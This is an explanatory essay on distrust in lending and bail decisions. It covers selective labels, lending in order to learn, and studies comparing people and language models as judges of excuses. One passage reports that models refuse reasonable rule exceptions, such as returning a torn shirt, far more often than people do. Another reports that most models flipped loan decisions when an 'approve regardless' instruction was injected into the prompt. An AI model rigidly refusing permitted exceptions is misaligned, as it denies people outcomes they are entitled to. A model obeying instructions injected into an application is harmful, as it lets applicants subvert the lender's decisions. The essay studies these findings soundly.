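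Knowles and colleagues argue that strict thresholds give too much influence to weak correlations. A lender that accepts almost no risk has already turned away everyone with a recent default. The remaining applicants all have good records, so small differences between them, perhaps in postcode or shopping habits, decide who gets a loan. Suppose an applicant has a 4% risk of default and the lender's threshold is 5%. A minor feature that raises her odds of default by 30% puts her at 5.1%, and she is refused. If the correlation is a fluke of the old data, the lender has refused her for no good reason. The paper reports no experiment to test this argument, and weak features can tip borderline cases at any threshold. How much worse a strict threshold makes the problem will depend on the data.

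Their more important point is that a lender gets feedback only on the people it accepts. Suppose a lender with the 20% threshold believes that a group of applicants has a 25% risk of default when the true figure is 15%. It refuses them all, missing an average profit of £250 on each, and never sees the repayments that would correct its belief. If it instead believes the risk is 15% when it is 25%, it lends, loses money and soon notices. Because of this selective labels problem, unwarranted distrust can persist indefinitely, whereas overconfidence in people tends to be corrected.

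Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing*, reach a similar result mathematically. In their model, a lender that updates its estimates using only the applicants it accepts can end up setting its threshold too high and turning away too many qualified people. Knowles and colleagues add that developers who worry mainly about wrongful grants may see many refusals as proof that the model is working.

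A refused person also gets no chance to build a better record. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) simulates this with credit scores from 1 to 10. A borrower who repays gains a point and one who defaults loses a point, but a refused applicant's score stays the same. Real credit files are less rigid, because people can build a record elsewhere, as GH tried to do by paying off her old debt.

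Mistakes can also spread between institutions. A letting agency might use GH's credit score to judge whether she will be a good tenant. The score doesn't show that her partner took her money, and the agency's software treats the low number as a stable trait. Knowles and colleagues compare this to the "fundamental attribution error", psychologists' term for the tendency to explain behaviour by character when circumstances explain it better. If the agency turns GH down and she moves to a poorer area, her new postcode may then count against her with an insurer. Each institution might think it has independent evidence about her, though it all comes from the same three missed payments.

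### Whether distrust makes people less trustworthy

Knowles and colleagues also claim that distrust can make people less trustworthy. People have reason to protect their reputation when they expect others to trust them, so someone whom every institution turns away gains little by being reliable. D'Cruz and colleagues draw the uncomfortable conclusion that, if distrust has this effect, the fact that others distrust someone is a reason, though not a conclusive one, to distrust him too, even if they were wrong at first.

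Their main evidence is an experiment with 90 MBA students, reported in Slepian and Ames's *Internalized Impressions* (2016). Two days before the game, the researchers photographed the students with neutral expressions, and online judges rated how trustworthy each face looked on a seven-point scale. The students played in pairs. Each privately drew a card marked "high" or "low" and chose whether to tell the truth about it, and then the two spent two or three minutes trying to persuade each other. A student earned 10 points if the partner believed a true claim, 20 if the partner believed a lie, and nothing if the partner did not believe the claim. A partner who believed a lie lost 20 points. Each student played ten partners, which produced 900 choices between truth and lies.

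The students told the truth 62% of the time. Each extra point of facial trustworthiness was associated with about 12 percentage points more truth-telling, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 1 to 24 points. Before playing, the students had predicted how often others would trust them and how often they themselves would be honest. Those with trustworthy-looking faces expected more trust, those who expected more trust planned to be more honest, and those who planned to be honest mostly were. Slepian and Ames suggest that people come to behave in line with how others have treated them all their lives.

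This is weak evidence that distrust causes bad behaviour. The researchers did not change the students' expectations or measure how others had treated them in the past. The students made their predictions after hearing the rules, so some may have expected to be trusted because they already planned to be honest. The correlation between expecting trust and telling the truth was only 0.21, so expectations account for about 4% of the variation in honesty. Slepian and Ames acknowledge that earlier work found no link between faces and trustworthy behaviour, and propose manipulating expectations as the next test.

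In a study of Chinese children aged 8 to 12, described in Scientific American, those with trustworthy-looking faces were more popular with their classmates, and this popularity predicted kinder and more trustworthy behaviour a year later. But popularity was not assigned at random, so something else about the children could explain both their popularity and their later behaviour.

Laboratory experiments test the idea more directly. In *The self-fulfilling property of trust*, Bacharach, Guerra and Zizzo asked one player how confident she was that another would honour her trust. They then gave the second player evidence about her confidence and asked him to estimate it. They found strong "trust responsiveness", meaning that people honoured trust because they believed the other player trusted them. They designed the experiment to distinguish this from other motives, such as returning a kindness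 or disliking inequality. *Is mistrust self-fulfilling?* (*Economics Letters*, 2009) found that most players who had received money from a partner gave less back when that partner had low expectations of them.

In a field experiment on a lending website, *Prosocial Compliance in P2P Lending* found that text messages expressing lenders' positive expectations considerably increased repayment, while warnings about the consequences of default had no lasting effect. *Angry Borrowers* (2021) found that a debt-collection tactic targeting the friends and family of people behind on their payments raised the default rate by 6 to 14 percentage points. The study could compare similar borrowers because overworked collectors never got to some of the loans.

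But all of these borrowers already had loans. Someone refused because of a score has no lender's trust to honour, so the effect would have to show up elsewhere, such as in how she treats her landlord or her next lender. It may also matter that the trust comes from a person. *A Personal Touch*, a randomised study of repayment reminders, found that messages reliably improved repayment only if they included the loan officer's name, and only among clients that officer had served before. If trust works through a relationship, a refusal by an automated system may do less damage than one by someone the applicant knows. But an institution that relies entirely on scores would also lose the benefit of personal trust.

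None of these studies randomly assigned people to be refused because of a score and then measured whether they became less reliable. The experiments make it fairly likely that people in a relationship behave better when they can see they are trusted. The broader claim that refusals by software gradually make people untrustworthy is still a plausible guess. The case against needless refusals holds even if refusal does not change people at all, because a lender who never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid can stay wrong about them.

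### Lending in order to learn

Knowles and colleagues propose that institutions adopt "humble trust", an idea from D'Cruz's earlier work. Developers should doubt their own scores and keep looking for information a model might lack. One method they cite, by Bakker and colleagues, keeps gathering facts about an applicant until the forecast is certain enough. Knowles and colleagues would also pass uncertain cases to a person. Their most distinctive proposal is that institutions trust some people who fall below the usual standard, to find out how they respond.

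A lender might do this purely for profit. Suppose the lender with the 20% threshold knows only that a new group's default rate is either 15% or 35%, with equal probability. Its best single estimate is 25%, so it would normally refuse the whole group. Instead, it lends to 100 of them as a trial, then decides whether to lend to the next 900.

| True default rate | Profit on 100 trial loans | Decision after the trial | Profit on the next 900 applicants |
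|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | £25,000 | Lend | £225,000 |
| 35% | −£75,000 | Refuse | £0 |
| **Average** | **−£25,000** | | **£112,500** |

The trial loses £25,000 on average but brings in £112,500 later, because the lender can stop if the results are bad and continue if they are good. It pays for itself if more than 200 further people from the group apply; with fewer, the lender is better off not running it. The calculation doesn't include the delay before the later profits or the small chance of misreading the trial.

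Knowles and colleagues point to a more general solution in Wei (2021). *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* works out how lenient a decision-maker should be at each stage if it wants the best total result and values later gains somewhat less than immediate ones. The best policy starts with a low bar and raises it as outcomes come in. Early on, a lender learns a lot from each loan, so it is worth making some that look slightly unprofitable. Once the lender has seen hundreds of repayments and defaults, it learns little from another loan, which is then worth making only if it looks profitable itself. In Wei (2020), *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, a decision-maker that cares only about its long-run average result never stops accepting people altogether, whatever outcomes it has seen so far.

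Yang and colleagues add limits that a cautious lender might want. Under their method, the lender approves applicants below the threshold only some of the time, and never below a floor that moves as the estimates improve. The lender can also start with a small loan or a card with a low limit. This puts less money at risk, but the lender learns less from it, since a person may repay a small loan and still default on a large one. In their simulations, starting small cost less but corrected the lender's errors more slowly.

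How low to set the floor is a similar choice. When Yang and colleagues lowered it, the method made more wrongful grants during the learning period but fewer wrongful refusals in the end, because it was quicker to identify people it had underestimated. It worked less well for small groups. In a test on census income data, the non-white group had only 1,080 qualified people, and the method's estimate for them was still off at the end. Lenders may therefore find it hardest to learn about the people they know least about, and the method doesn't ensure that trial loans are shared fairly between groups.

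Knowles and colleagues think software has an advantage here because developers can change a threshold, while people cannot simply decide to feel more trusting. This is a good point, and a surprising one from a group that includes two of the leading advocates of human empathy. Lending to learn requires only a willingness to take a chance on someone, and an institution can write that into a rule without anyone imagining the applicant's situation. But the rule does not establish whether an old default was her fault.

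### Who pays for the extra trust

Simulations can understate how much lenders would lose by experimenting. In *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulated debt-collection system, making 8% of decisions exploratory lowered the performance score by only about 0.5%. But a poor choice of how to collect a debt usually does less damage than an unpaid loan, and the study did not measure the full effect on cash. Trials in which lenders actually lent to people they would normally refuse are more informative, but their results conflict.

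*Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2008) reports an experiment with a South African lender that charged 200% annual interest. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Small Consumer Loans for the Working Poor in South Africa*, the sample was 787 people whom the lender had rejected under its normal rules but considered potentially creditworthy. Karlan and Zinman randomised which of them got a loan. *Expanding Credit Access* reports significant net benefits for the borrowers, and J-PAL's *Small Individual Loans and Mental Health in South Africa* adds that the extra loans were profitable, though much less so than the lender's ordinary loans. Borrowers also reported more stress.

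In a trial in Bosnia and Herzegovina, loan officers picked out applicants they would normally have turned down, and researchers offered loans to a random subset of them. EBRD's *Microfinance at the margin* reports that there were 1,198 applicants and that failure to repay was three times as common among these borrowers as among regular first-time clients. J-PAL puts the lender's loss at about US$268 for every US$1,000 lent, though *Business and Society* gives that figure as the loss per borrower. The borrowers didn't clearly gain either. Augsburg, De Haas and colleagues (2015), in *The Impacts of Microcredit*, found more self-employment but no evidence of higher household income, and some evidence that people cut their spending and savings.

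The Bosnian trial ran during the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, when repayment collapsed at many of the country's lenders, so it may exaggerate the usual cost. The South African result may be too encouraging, because the lender charged a very high interest rate and had already screened out the applicants it considered hopeless. A high rate raises G and therefore the threshold, so risky lending becomes profitable through what the people who repay are charged. Neither trial shows what would happen if a bank lent at ordinary rates to a random selection of everyone its score rejects.

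A lender can limit its risk by experimenting only with applicants who score near the cutoff for approval. *The Impact of Microcredit in the Philippines*, from Innovations for Poverty Action, describes a lender that randomised its decisions for 1,601 applicants with middling scores, approving 1,272 and rejecting 329. Such a lender learns about the people it is least sure of, without lending to those it has strong reasons to refuse. But if a borrower turns out to be reliable and her credit file records this, competing lenders can offer her a cheaper loan without having paid for the trial. Private lenders will therefore tend to experiment less than would be good for everyone, which strengthens the case for public loan guarantees.

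Knowles and colleagues want institutions to count wrongful refusals as a cost, for instance by having an ethics board consider them alongside wrongful grants. They do not suggest a figure, but the threshold formula shows the effect of including one. If a wrongful refusal costs the applicant an amount W, and the lender counts this in full, the threshold becomes (G + W) / (G + W + L). With W at £1,000 and the earlier values for G and L, the threshold rises from 20% to 33%, so the lender would accept all 1,000 applicants with a 25% risk. The lender would lose £250,000, while the 750 applicants who repaid would gain £750,000 between them.

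The calculation should also include the harm to the other 250, who would be left with a debt they cannot repay and a worse credit record. If this harm comes to £4,000 for each defaulter, the threshold falls back to exactly 20%. An institution that counts only its own losses will be too strict, but if it then adds only the harm of refusing people, and not the harm of lending to them unwisely, it will be too generous.

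The objection that other people bear the risk is stronger for bail than for credit, because a lender's shareholders chose to invest, while the victim of a released defendant agreed to nothing. Few people would accept a court releasing someone it believed to be violent in order to improve its data. But detention also does harm, so refusing when in doubt is not a neutral policy. The main risk with the 21-year-old shoplifting suspect is that he misses a hearing, so the court could release him with a text reminder and learn from what he does. If he misses it, the harm to the public is mostly a wasted morning in court and a warrant, which is modest compared with jailing a man who would probably have come back.

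## Laboratory tests of people and language models as judges of character

A judge may feel that she can tell, by talking to a defendant, whether he will come back to court. D'Cruz and colleagues give her some support, since they assume that people understand one another well enough to recognise an excuse. They also assume that software cannot weigh an excuse at all. Psychologists have spent decades testing how well people read strangers. Tests of software are much newer, because few systems before ChatGPT could read a letter like GH's and give an answer.

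### How well people read strangers

People are poor at telling when a stranger is lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents, covering 24,483 people who judged statements without special training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies.

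Suppose 100 applicants each give a lender an excuse, and 80 are telling the truth. A loan officer with this level of accuracy would believe about 49 of the honest applicants and 11 of the liars. About 82% of the people she believed would be honest, barely more than the 80% among all applicants. She would also have disbelieved 31 honest people. Real officials can do better if they ask follow-up questions or check documents, which the people in most of these experiments could not do.

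Longer meetings seem to help with some judgements. In *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation*, Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) let small groups of strangers talk for about half an hour before playing a game in which each could cooperate or cheat. The players predicted one another's choices better than chance. Most bail hearings are shorter than those conversations. Slepian and Ames acknowledged that the evidence on judgements from faces alone is mixed.

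Meeting someone can also make predictions about them less accurate. In *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* (2013), Dana, Dawes and Peterson asked students to predict the grades of two fellow students. They had background information about both, including earlier grades, and interviewed one of them, asking whatever they liked. Their predictions were less accurate for the student they had interviewed. In one version, the interviewee secretly used a random system to choose answers, and the interviewers were just as confident in their impressions. Dana and colleagues suggest that people can make sense of almost anything an interviewee says, and that the resulting impression distracts them from better information. However, the study tested predictions of grades rather than judgments of character, and an interview might still reveal a fact that excuses someone.

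*Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports the most awkward results for the empathy argument. In 25 experiments, the researchers told some participants to adopt another person's perspective in tasks such as reading emotions from faces, spotting lies and predicting a spouse's preferences. This produced no consistent improvement in accuracy and, if anything, a slight loss, although most people expected it to help. Participants' guesses became less self-centred but no more accurate, whereas talking to the other person did improve accuracy. On this evidence, a lender who wants to understand GH should ask her what happened rather than expect to work it out by imagining her life.

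People also feel more empathy for some people than for others. Cikara and colleagues (2014), in *Their Pain Gives Us Pleasure*, put participants into competing teams and told them about good and bad events in the lives of both teams' members. Participants felt less empathy for the other team, and sometimes took pleasure in its members' misfortunes, although the events had nothing to do with the competition. The bias persisted when participants learned that the rival team had fallen behind, but it shrank when the teams seemed less like unified groups. A loan officer and an applicant are not on rival teams, so the experiment probably overstates the usual problem, but it shows that simply assigning people to competing teams can create a bias.

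In *Empathy Is Hard Work* (2019), Cameron and colleagues repeatedly asked 1,204 participants across 11 studies to choose between a task that required empathy and one that did not. Most preferred to avoid empathy, and those who found it more tiring and thought they were worse at it avoided it more. When the researchers led participants to believe they were good at empathising, the avoidance disappeared. Training might therefore help officials, but a bank cannot assume that a busy clerk will empathise just because she can.

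These experiments measured forecasts, lie detection and willingness to empathise. None tested whether empathy helps people decide if someone is to blame. They still weaken the assumption that a human reviewer will understand an applicant just because the reviewer is human.

### Judging people from a description

A language model usually receives only text about an applicant. Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, compared how models and people judged the same written descriptions. Their study used a standard psychological account that divides trustworthiness into competence, benevolence (wanting good things for the person who trusts you) and integrity (keeping to principles that person accepts).

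In the five scenarios, an employee rates a senior manager, someone decides how much to lend a friend who is starting a business, and someone else decides how much to donate to a friend's nonprofit. A young woman decides how many days to spend in dangerous terrain with a trip instructor she found online, and a mother decides how many hours to leave her child with a babysitter she found the same way. Each description presented the person as high or low in competence, benevolence and integrity, and gave an age of 20, 40 or 60, a gender, and a religion (Christian, Jewish or Muslim). Five models from OpenAI and Google each answered all 144 versions of each scenario 12 times, or 43,200 runs in all. About 1,000 people took part, roughly 200 per scenario, and each read one description. After giving a number, such as a loan amount, models and people rated the described person on each of the three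 traits from 1 to 5.

Both people's and models' ratings reflected the differences in the descriptions, but the models' ratings were more extreme. Models rated the highly competent manager an average of 3.58 points more competent than the incompetent one, while people rated the two only 1.57 points apart. The models' decisions also followed their ratings more closely. In the babysitter scenario, the three traits and the demographic details together explained 56% to 84% of the variation in a model's answers, but only 21% in people's.

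People tended to form one overall impression, which psychologists call a halo effect. If they rated the manager as more competent, they usually rated him as more honest too, with a correlation of 0.54, whereas the models' correlations ranged from about 0 to 0.35. The descriptions set each trait separately, so people were inferring honesty from competence. The models mostly kept closer to the text, although GPT-4o mini linked the trip instructor's competence and integrity even more strongly than people did.

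The loan scenario produced the largest demographic differences. The table gives Lerman and Dover's estimates, in dollars, of how much each factor changed the loan when the others were held constant. Figures in brackets are too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

| Change in the applicant | GPT-5 | GPT-4o mini | o3-mini | Gemini 2 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
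| One more point of competence | +16,524 | +5,923 | +17,573 | +7,167 | +10,831 | +4,148 |
| One more point of integrity | +9,902 | +4,823 | +10,335 | +11,489 | +13,950 | +8,910 |
| One more point of benevolence | −1,905 | −527 | −5,577 | (+484) | (−1,305) | −7,508 |
| Man instead of woman | +5,415 | +2,676 | +7,302 | +1,912 | +7,684 | (−4,270) |
| Aged 60 instead of 20 | +23,155 | +16,626 | +34,683 | +10,788 | +14,517 | (−4,174) |
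| Muslim instead of Christian | −6,156 | −4,955 | (−554) | (−275) | (+925) | (+3,746) |
| Jewish instead of Christian | (+3,017) | +1,749 | +13,860 | +2,619 | +13,094 | (+4,518) |

All five models lent more to men and to older applicants when the descriptions were otherwise identical. The prompt did not include the planned size of the business, so the age gap might reflect an assumption that older founders need more money, but younger applicants would still get less.

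The direction of religious bias differed between models, and sometimes between scenarios for the same model. GPT-5 lent a Muslim founder about $6,000 less than a Christian one, but gave a Muslim's nonprofit $113 more. Gemini 2 Flash recommended about 18 fewer days with a 60-year-old trip instructor than with a 20-year-old, while Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended one day more. The babysitter scenario showed little demographic bias, and the ratings of managers showed almost none. A bank that tested a model for bias on one kind of decision would therefore learn little about its bias in another. Lerman and Dover conclude that institutions need to evaluate each model separately.

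Lerman and Dover also conclude that the models were more biased than the people. Hebrew University's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI's Judgments of People* (2026), which announced the paper's publication in *Proceedings of the Royal Society A*, prominently repeats this conclusion. The evidence for this comparison is weaker than the evidence that the models were biased. Each model answered the loan question about 1,700 times, while only 201 people answered it, once each, and their answers varied widely. A human bias of $4,000 could easily go unnoticed in such a sample. The survey participants also had no money at stake and may have known that they shouldn't lend less to a woman. The finding that people penalise benevolence is also uncertain, because their ratings of benevolence and integrity were so closely correlated (0.87) that the separate effects of the two traits are hard to estimate.

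A more basic limit is that the people in the scenarios are fictional, so nobody can know which loans would have been repaid. The experiment measures how closely models' judgments match those of human participants, which may be wrong. The descriptions also make it more or less explicit whether someone is honest, and include no broken commitments that need explaining. Trusting a babysitter described as reliable is much easier than deciding whether GH's missed payments count against her.

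### Testing whether an excuse makes a difference

In January 2024, Kidder and colleagues made an early attempt to give a model an excuse, presenting GPT-4 with the case of the job applicant who had a gap in his employment because he was caring for his dying parent. GPT-4 praised the skills he might have gained as a carer, but also raised possible problems, such as outdated skills and consistency with other candidates. When asked to choose, it leaned towards reconsidering him.

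This exchange shows that GPT-4 could produce a sensible answer, but not that the excuse affected it. GPT-4 was not asked about a second candidate who had spent the same months surfing. If it would have reconsidered him too, the dying parent made no difference to its answer. Kidder and colleagues presented the exchange as an illustration, not an experiment.

Some tests measure whether models can work out what other people believe, which matters because an excuse often depends on what someone knew at the time. Michal Kosinski found in 2023 that GPT-4 did much better than older models on a classic test for children, who have to predict what a person who sees a container with a misleading label will think is inside. Tomer Ullman then made small changes to the task. When the container was transparent, so that anyone could see the contents, a language model still predicted that the label would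 fool the person. Developers have long since replaced the models in both studies, but Ullman's method remains useful because a model that understands an excuse should change its verdict when a small change to the story makes the excuse invalid.

*FairFund-Bench* (2026) applies this method to pleas for help with the rent that are identical except for the name and one paragraph. In one example, the writer has lost shifts because she has no car. One version doesn't explain why she has no car. In another, an accident damaged it, and in a third, she put off checking an engine fault until the car broke down. Two more versions give her a stigmatised past, with or without signs that she has changed. If a model recommends more money after the accident than after the neglected engine fault, the cause must be influencing its answer. Swapping the names shows whether the model responds differently to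 the same excuse depending on who gives it.

Such comparisons also show whether a person's circumstances help cause the decision, which Kidder and colleagues say they must if the person's right to be an exception is to be respected. Researchers can find this out without settling whether the model understands anything.

Several studies from 2026 suggest that models often reach verdicts similar to people's but attribute different motives to the person being judged. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), people and five models rated individuals who had reported wrongdoing or kept silent. Most of the models, like the human participants, gave higher character ratings to those who had reported it. But on a six-point scale they rated altruistic motives 1.13 points higher than people did, and competitive motives 1.07 points lower.

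This difference matters if trustworthiness depends on motives. A model with such a generous view might approve of a borrower who repaid for selfish reasons and say she acted out of concern for others. Her lender would still get his money back, and the explanation would mislead him only if he used it to predict how she would behave once those selfish reasons were gone.

Some excuses, such as pressure from a partner, depend on what it is reasonable to expect of someone. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) asked models and people 25 questions about what is reasonable in law. The models' typical answers were fairly close to people's overall, but there were exceptions. On a question about detaining immigrants, a model's answer was higher than a person's in about 94% of pairings. The models' answers also varied much less than people's. This consistency protects applicants from the luck of which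 official they get, but an applicant whom a model judges too harshly can expect the same answer if she asks again.

### Which excuses hold up

Language models' moral verdicts seem especially unstable when they blame nobody. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models accounts of personal conflicts, then varied the wording or added persuasive cues. Verdicts changed in 54% of cases where the model had originally found nobody at fault, but in only 9% of cases where it had blamed someone other than the narrator.

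The direction of the changes is also worrying, because models put more blame on narrators who criticised themselves, treating the self-criticism as an honest admission. They treated narrators' defences of themselves with scepticism, and such appeals could backfire. People may well respond the same way, and self-serving claims deserve some caution. But someone who has lived with a controlling partner may blame herself for things that were not her fault. If GH wrote that she had been stupid with money, a model that accepted that description would get her case wrong.

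Models can also err in the opposite direction. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of ChatGPT 5. The models showed less of a halo effect than human benchmarks, but more of the "virtuous victim effect", a tendency to see people as morally better because someone has wronged them. In GH's case, this would mean treating the abuse as evidence that she is unusually honest, when it is only a reason not to hold the missed payments against her. Results also varied between models and between runs, and some models, especially Claude Sonnet 4, occasionally refused to answer.

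Emotional language unrelated to the facts can also affect judgments. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) added emotion to moral scenarios and found that it shifted the ratings of seven models, with larger shifts in smaller models. Human participants showed no systematic shift. The models' response resembles emotional contagion more than empathy, since the emotion changes the verdict without revealing anything about the person's situation. The ratings don't show whether the models felt anything.

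### Excuses that conflict with a rule

Institutions usually give staff a policy to apply rather than ask for their moral opinion, and an applicant with an excuse wants them to make an exception. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) compared 303 Americans with 13 models in ten such situations, and varied how far each case broke the rule. In the April 2026 version of the paper, the models included GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

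In the case most like GH's, a shop accepts returns only of shirts in their original condition, and a customer wants to return one that arrived torn. About 73% of people would accept the return, many of them because the customer was not to blame. Models nearly always refused. One of o1's answers was simply that the shirt was not in its original condition. In another case, a family earned one dollar too much to qualify for welfare benefits, and 79% of people approved the benefits anyway.

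People were less lenient about larger violations. About 91% refused a delivery when the address was 15 miles outside a company's delivery area, but only 40% refused when it was 0.01 miles outside. The models' answers hardly depended on the distance. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 combinations of situation and severity. Google's Gemini models were the most flexible, but still refused significantly more often than people in 48.

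Asking a model to reason about ethics did little to bring its decisions closer to people's. GPT-4o refused to pay $10.01 for flour when a friend had set a limit of $10, and justified this first by the consequences and then by the virtue of integrity. Asking GPT-4o mini to reason step by step reduced the average gap between its refusal rate and people's only from 45 to 41 percentage points.

Further training worked much better. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 50 people's decisions and explanations in one situation at a time, and the average gap fell from 43 points to 16. In situations it had not been trained on, the gap was 24 points, so some flexibility carried over. When GPT-4o was trained on yes-or-no answers alone, the gap was 29 points, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better with such answers than with explanations. The models' rigidity therefore reflects how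 developers trained them rather than a fixed limit of the technology.

Institutions should not necessarily want the human pattern. The participants were members of the public who would not have to answer to an employer or explain to the next family, two dollars over the limit, why they did not qualify. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues acknowledge that professionals may follow policies more closely. A welfare office might reasonably prefer a strict clerk and a separate appeal. Refusing to refund the torn shirt is a clearer failure, because a rule about the condition of returned goods presumably exists to stop customers from damaging them, and the refusal does not serve that purpose.

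Rigidity also helps when a sad story has no bearing on the decision. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) gave eight models rule-bound decisions in healthcare, finance and education. In one, a homeowner with a credit score of 672 wants to refinance a mortgage, which requires a score of 680. The researchers added either a vivid account of hardship or an irrelevant passage of similar length, such as one about a botanical garden. In a third version, they raised the score to 700, which should change the answer.

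The hardship stories made almost no difference. The effect was 0.003 on Cohen's h, a measure of the gap between two percentages. If the models approved half of the applicants without a story, adding one would change the approval rate by less than a fifth of a percentage point. The models responded correctly in 82% of the checks in which a relevant fact changed. The stories still had little effect when the researchers removed the instruction to ignore them. However, seven of the eight models reversed their decisions when the prompt contained a direct instruction to approve regardless. A lender using such a model would have to prevent applicants from slipping instructions into their letters.

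Chun and Elkins contrast this with human effects of 0.3 to 0.8, or roughly 15 to 36 percentage points from a starting rate of 50%. Those figures come from earlier research on other tasks, including 48 studies of jurors told to disregard inadmissible evidence. Nobody gave the mortgage case to loan officers, so the claim that models are a hundred times less sensitive is only a rough comparison. The researchers also deliberately wrote stories with no relevant information. Their result shows that models can resist emotional pressure, but GH's letter contains a fact that arguably should change the lender's mind, and a model that ignores everything in a personal statement would miss it.

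### Judges and sympathetic defendants

Law gives decision-makers more discretion than a shop's returns policy does. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run with 31 US federal judges. The judges and the model decided an appeal in a war crimes case from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The researchers varied whether they presented the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent.

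Sympathy influenced the judges, and precedent had relatively little effect on them. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, much as law students had. Posner and Saran asked the model to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and even told it to consider sympathy, according to their summary of the experiment, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). Its answers acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

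The experiment does not show that experienced judges depart from rules because they have learned when the rules lead to injustice, though the summary suggests this and it may be true. A sympathetic portrayal is not an excuse. The threat that James Tyrone Woodson described would reduce his blame even if the jury found him unpleasant, and a defendant whom nobody likes has good reason to prefer a judge who ignores such impressions. In a 2026 lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said the defendant's attributes influenced the human judges only at the margins. He also described a second experiment, about which jurisdiction's law applied, in which human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes while the models made none.

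In a broader test, *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with members of the public and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide according to justice, while people balanced the two. Asking the models to consider sympathy for the parties made them somewhat less rigid, which Posner and Saran had not managed to do, but the models remained much more rigid than people.

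This helps to explain why GPT-4 was generous to the carer while later models refused to take back a torn shirt. GPT-4's prompt asked what an employer should do and gave it no policy to enforce. These models tend to apply a rule if the prompt contains one, and otherwise tend to give a moral opinion that resembles people's. An institution that writes instructions for a model is therefore deciding, perhaps without realising it, how much excuses will count.

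### Verdicts, empathy and whether the excuse is true

D'Cruz and colleagues claimed in 2022 that no existing system could reason about moral excuses. This is still true of credit scores and the PSA, but not of language models, if reasoning about an excuse means taking in the story, giving a sensible verdict and offering relevant reasons. GPT-4 could do that by January 2024, and after only 50 examples, GPT-4o became much more willing to make the exceptions that people make.

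But one sensible answer is weak evidence of good judgment. Models reverse their verdicts too easily on whether anyone is to blame, and apply rules where most people would see a good reason not to. Their stated reasons may also differ from whatever produced the verdict, as Posner warned in his lecture. The models named in these experiments range from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and its contemporaries, all at least a year old by October 2026. Newer models may be less rigid or less easily swayed, so a lender would have to repeat the tests on the model it planned to use, with its own rules and its applicants' excuses.

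The claim that software cannot empathise is harder to test, since a model could reach the right verdict on GH without sharing her fear. Kidder and colleagues accept that models are getting better at simulating empathy and can make people feel heard even though nobody is listening. So good wording is poor evidence that anyone has considered a case. A bank could calculate a refusal from three missed payments and have a language model write GH a moving letter. The letter would sound more empathetic than the default marker on her file, but her circumstances would have had no more influence on the decision.

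A human signature on the letter would also be weak evidence that the signer had empathized with the person or judged them accurately. Cameron's participants avoided empathy when they could, and those in *Perspective Mistaking* became no more accurate when they tried to take another person's perspective. If empathy matters because it helps reviewers find excuses that a form leaves out, an institution should measure whether its reviewers find more of them than a model does.

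A good verdict or real empathy doesn't show that the story is true. An invented account of an abusive partner can be as moving as a real one, and language models make such accounts easier to write. GH's lender could check her story by having a clerk or a program use bank records to trace where her maternity pay went. Without paperwork, checking is harder because somebody has to decide how far to believe her, and most people do little better than chance at telling truth from lies. The lender could phone a support worker who knew her at the time, or lend a small amount and see whether she repays it.

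## Forecasting accuracy in court and loan records

Court and loan files record what real people did after a judge or lender trusted them, so researchers can use these records to test forecasts, which they can't do with fictional people. In the largest studies of bail, statistical forecasts beat judges by a wide margin. Anyone who wants humans to keep a say in these decisions has to account for that margin.

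### Bail decisions in New York City

The best-known study, which Morin-Martel relies on, is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018). They examined 758,027 bail decisions from New York City from 2008 to 2013 and trained an algorithm to forecast what defendants would do if released, using only information that judges had at the hearing. The algorithm consists of many decision trees, each sorting defendants by a series of questions about their records. Each new tree corrects errors that the earlier ones left.

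The selective labels problem prevents a simple comparison, because the files don't show what jailed defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using the fact that New York assigns cases to judges more or less at random, and that some judges are much more lenient than others.

Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge are each randomly assigned 100 defendants, so the two groups should be about equally risky. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court. The strict judge releases 70, of whom 13 miss court. By jailing 20 more people, the strict judge has prevented about 5 missed hearings.

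The algorithm then gets the lenient judge's 90 files and picks the 20 riskiest people to jail. The researchers know which of the 90 missed court. If 9 of those 20 did, jailing them would have left 70 people free and 9 missed hearings. The strict judge also left 70 people free but had 13 missed hearings, so the algorithm chose better. The comparison is fair only if strict and lenient judges are about equally good at noticing things that aren't in the files.

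This still gives no information about the 10 people whom even the lenient judge jailed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that, for defendants like these, Kleinberg and colleagues tried a range of assumptions about how much the judges had seen that was not in the algorithm's data.

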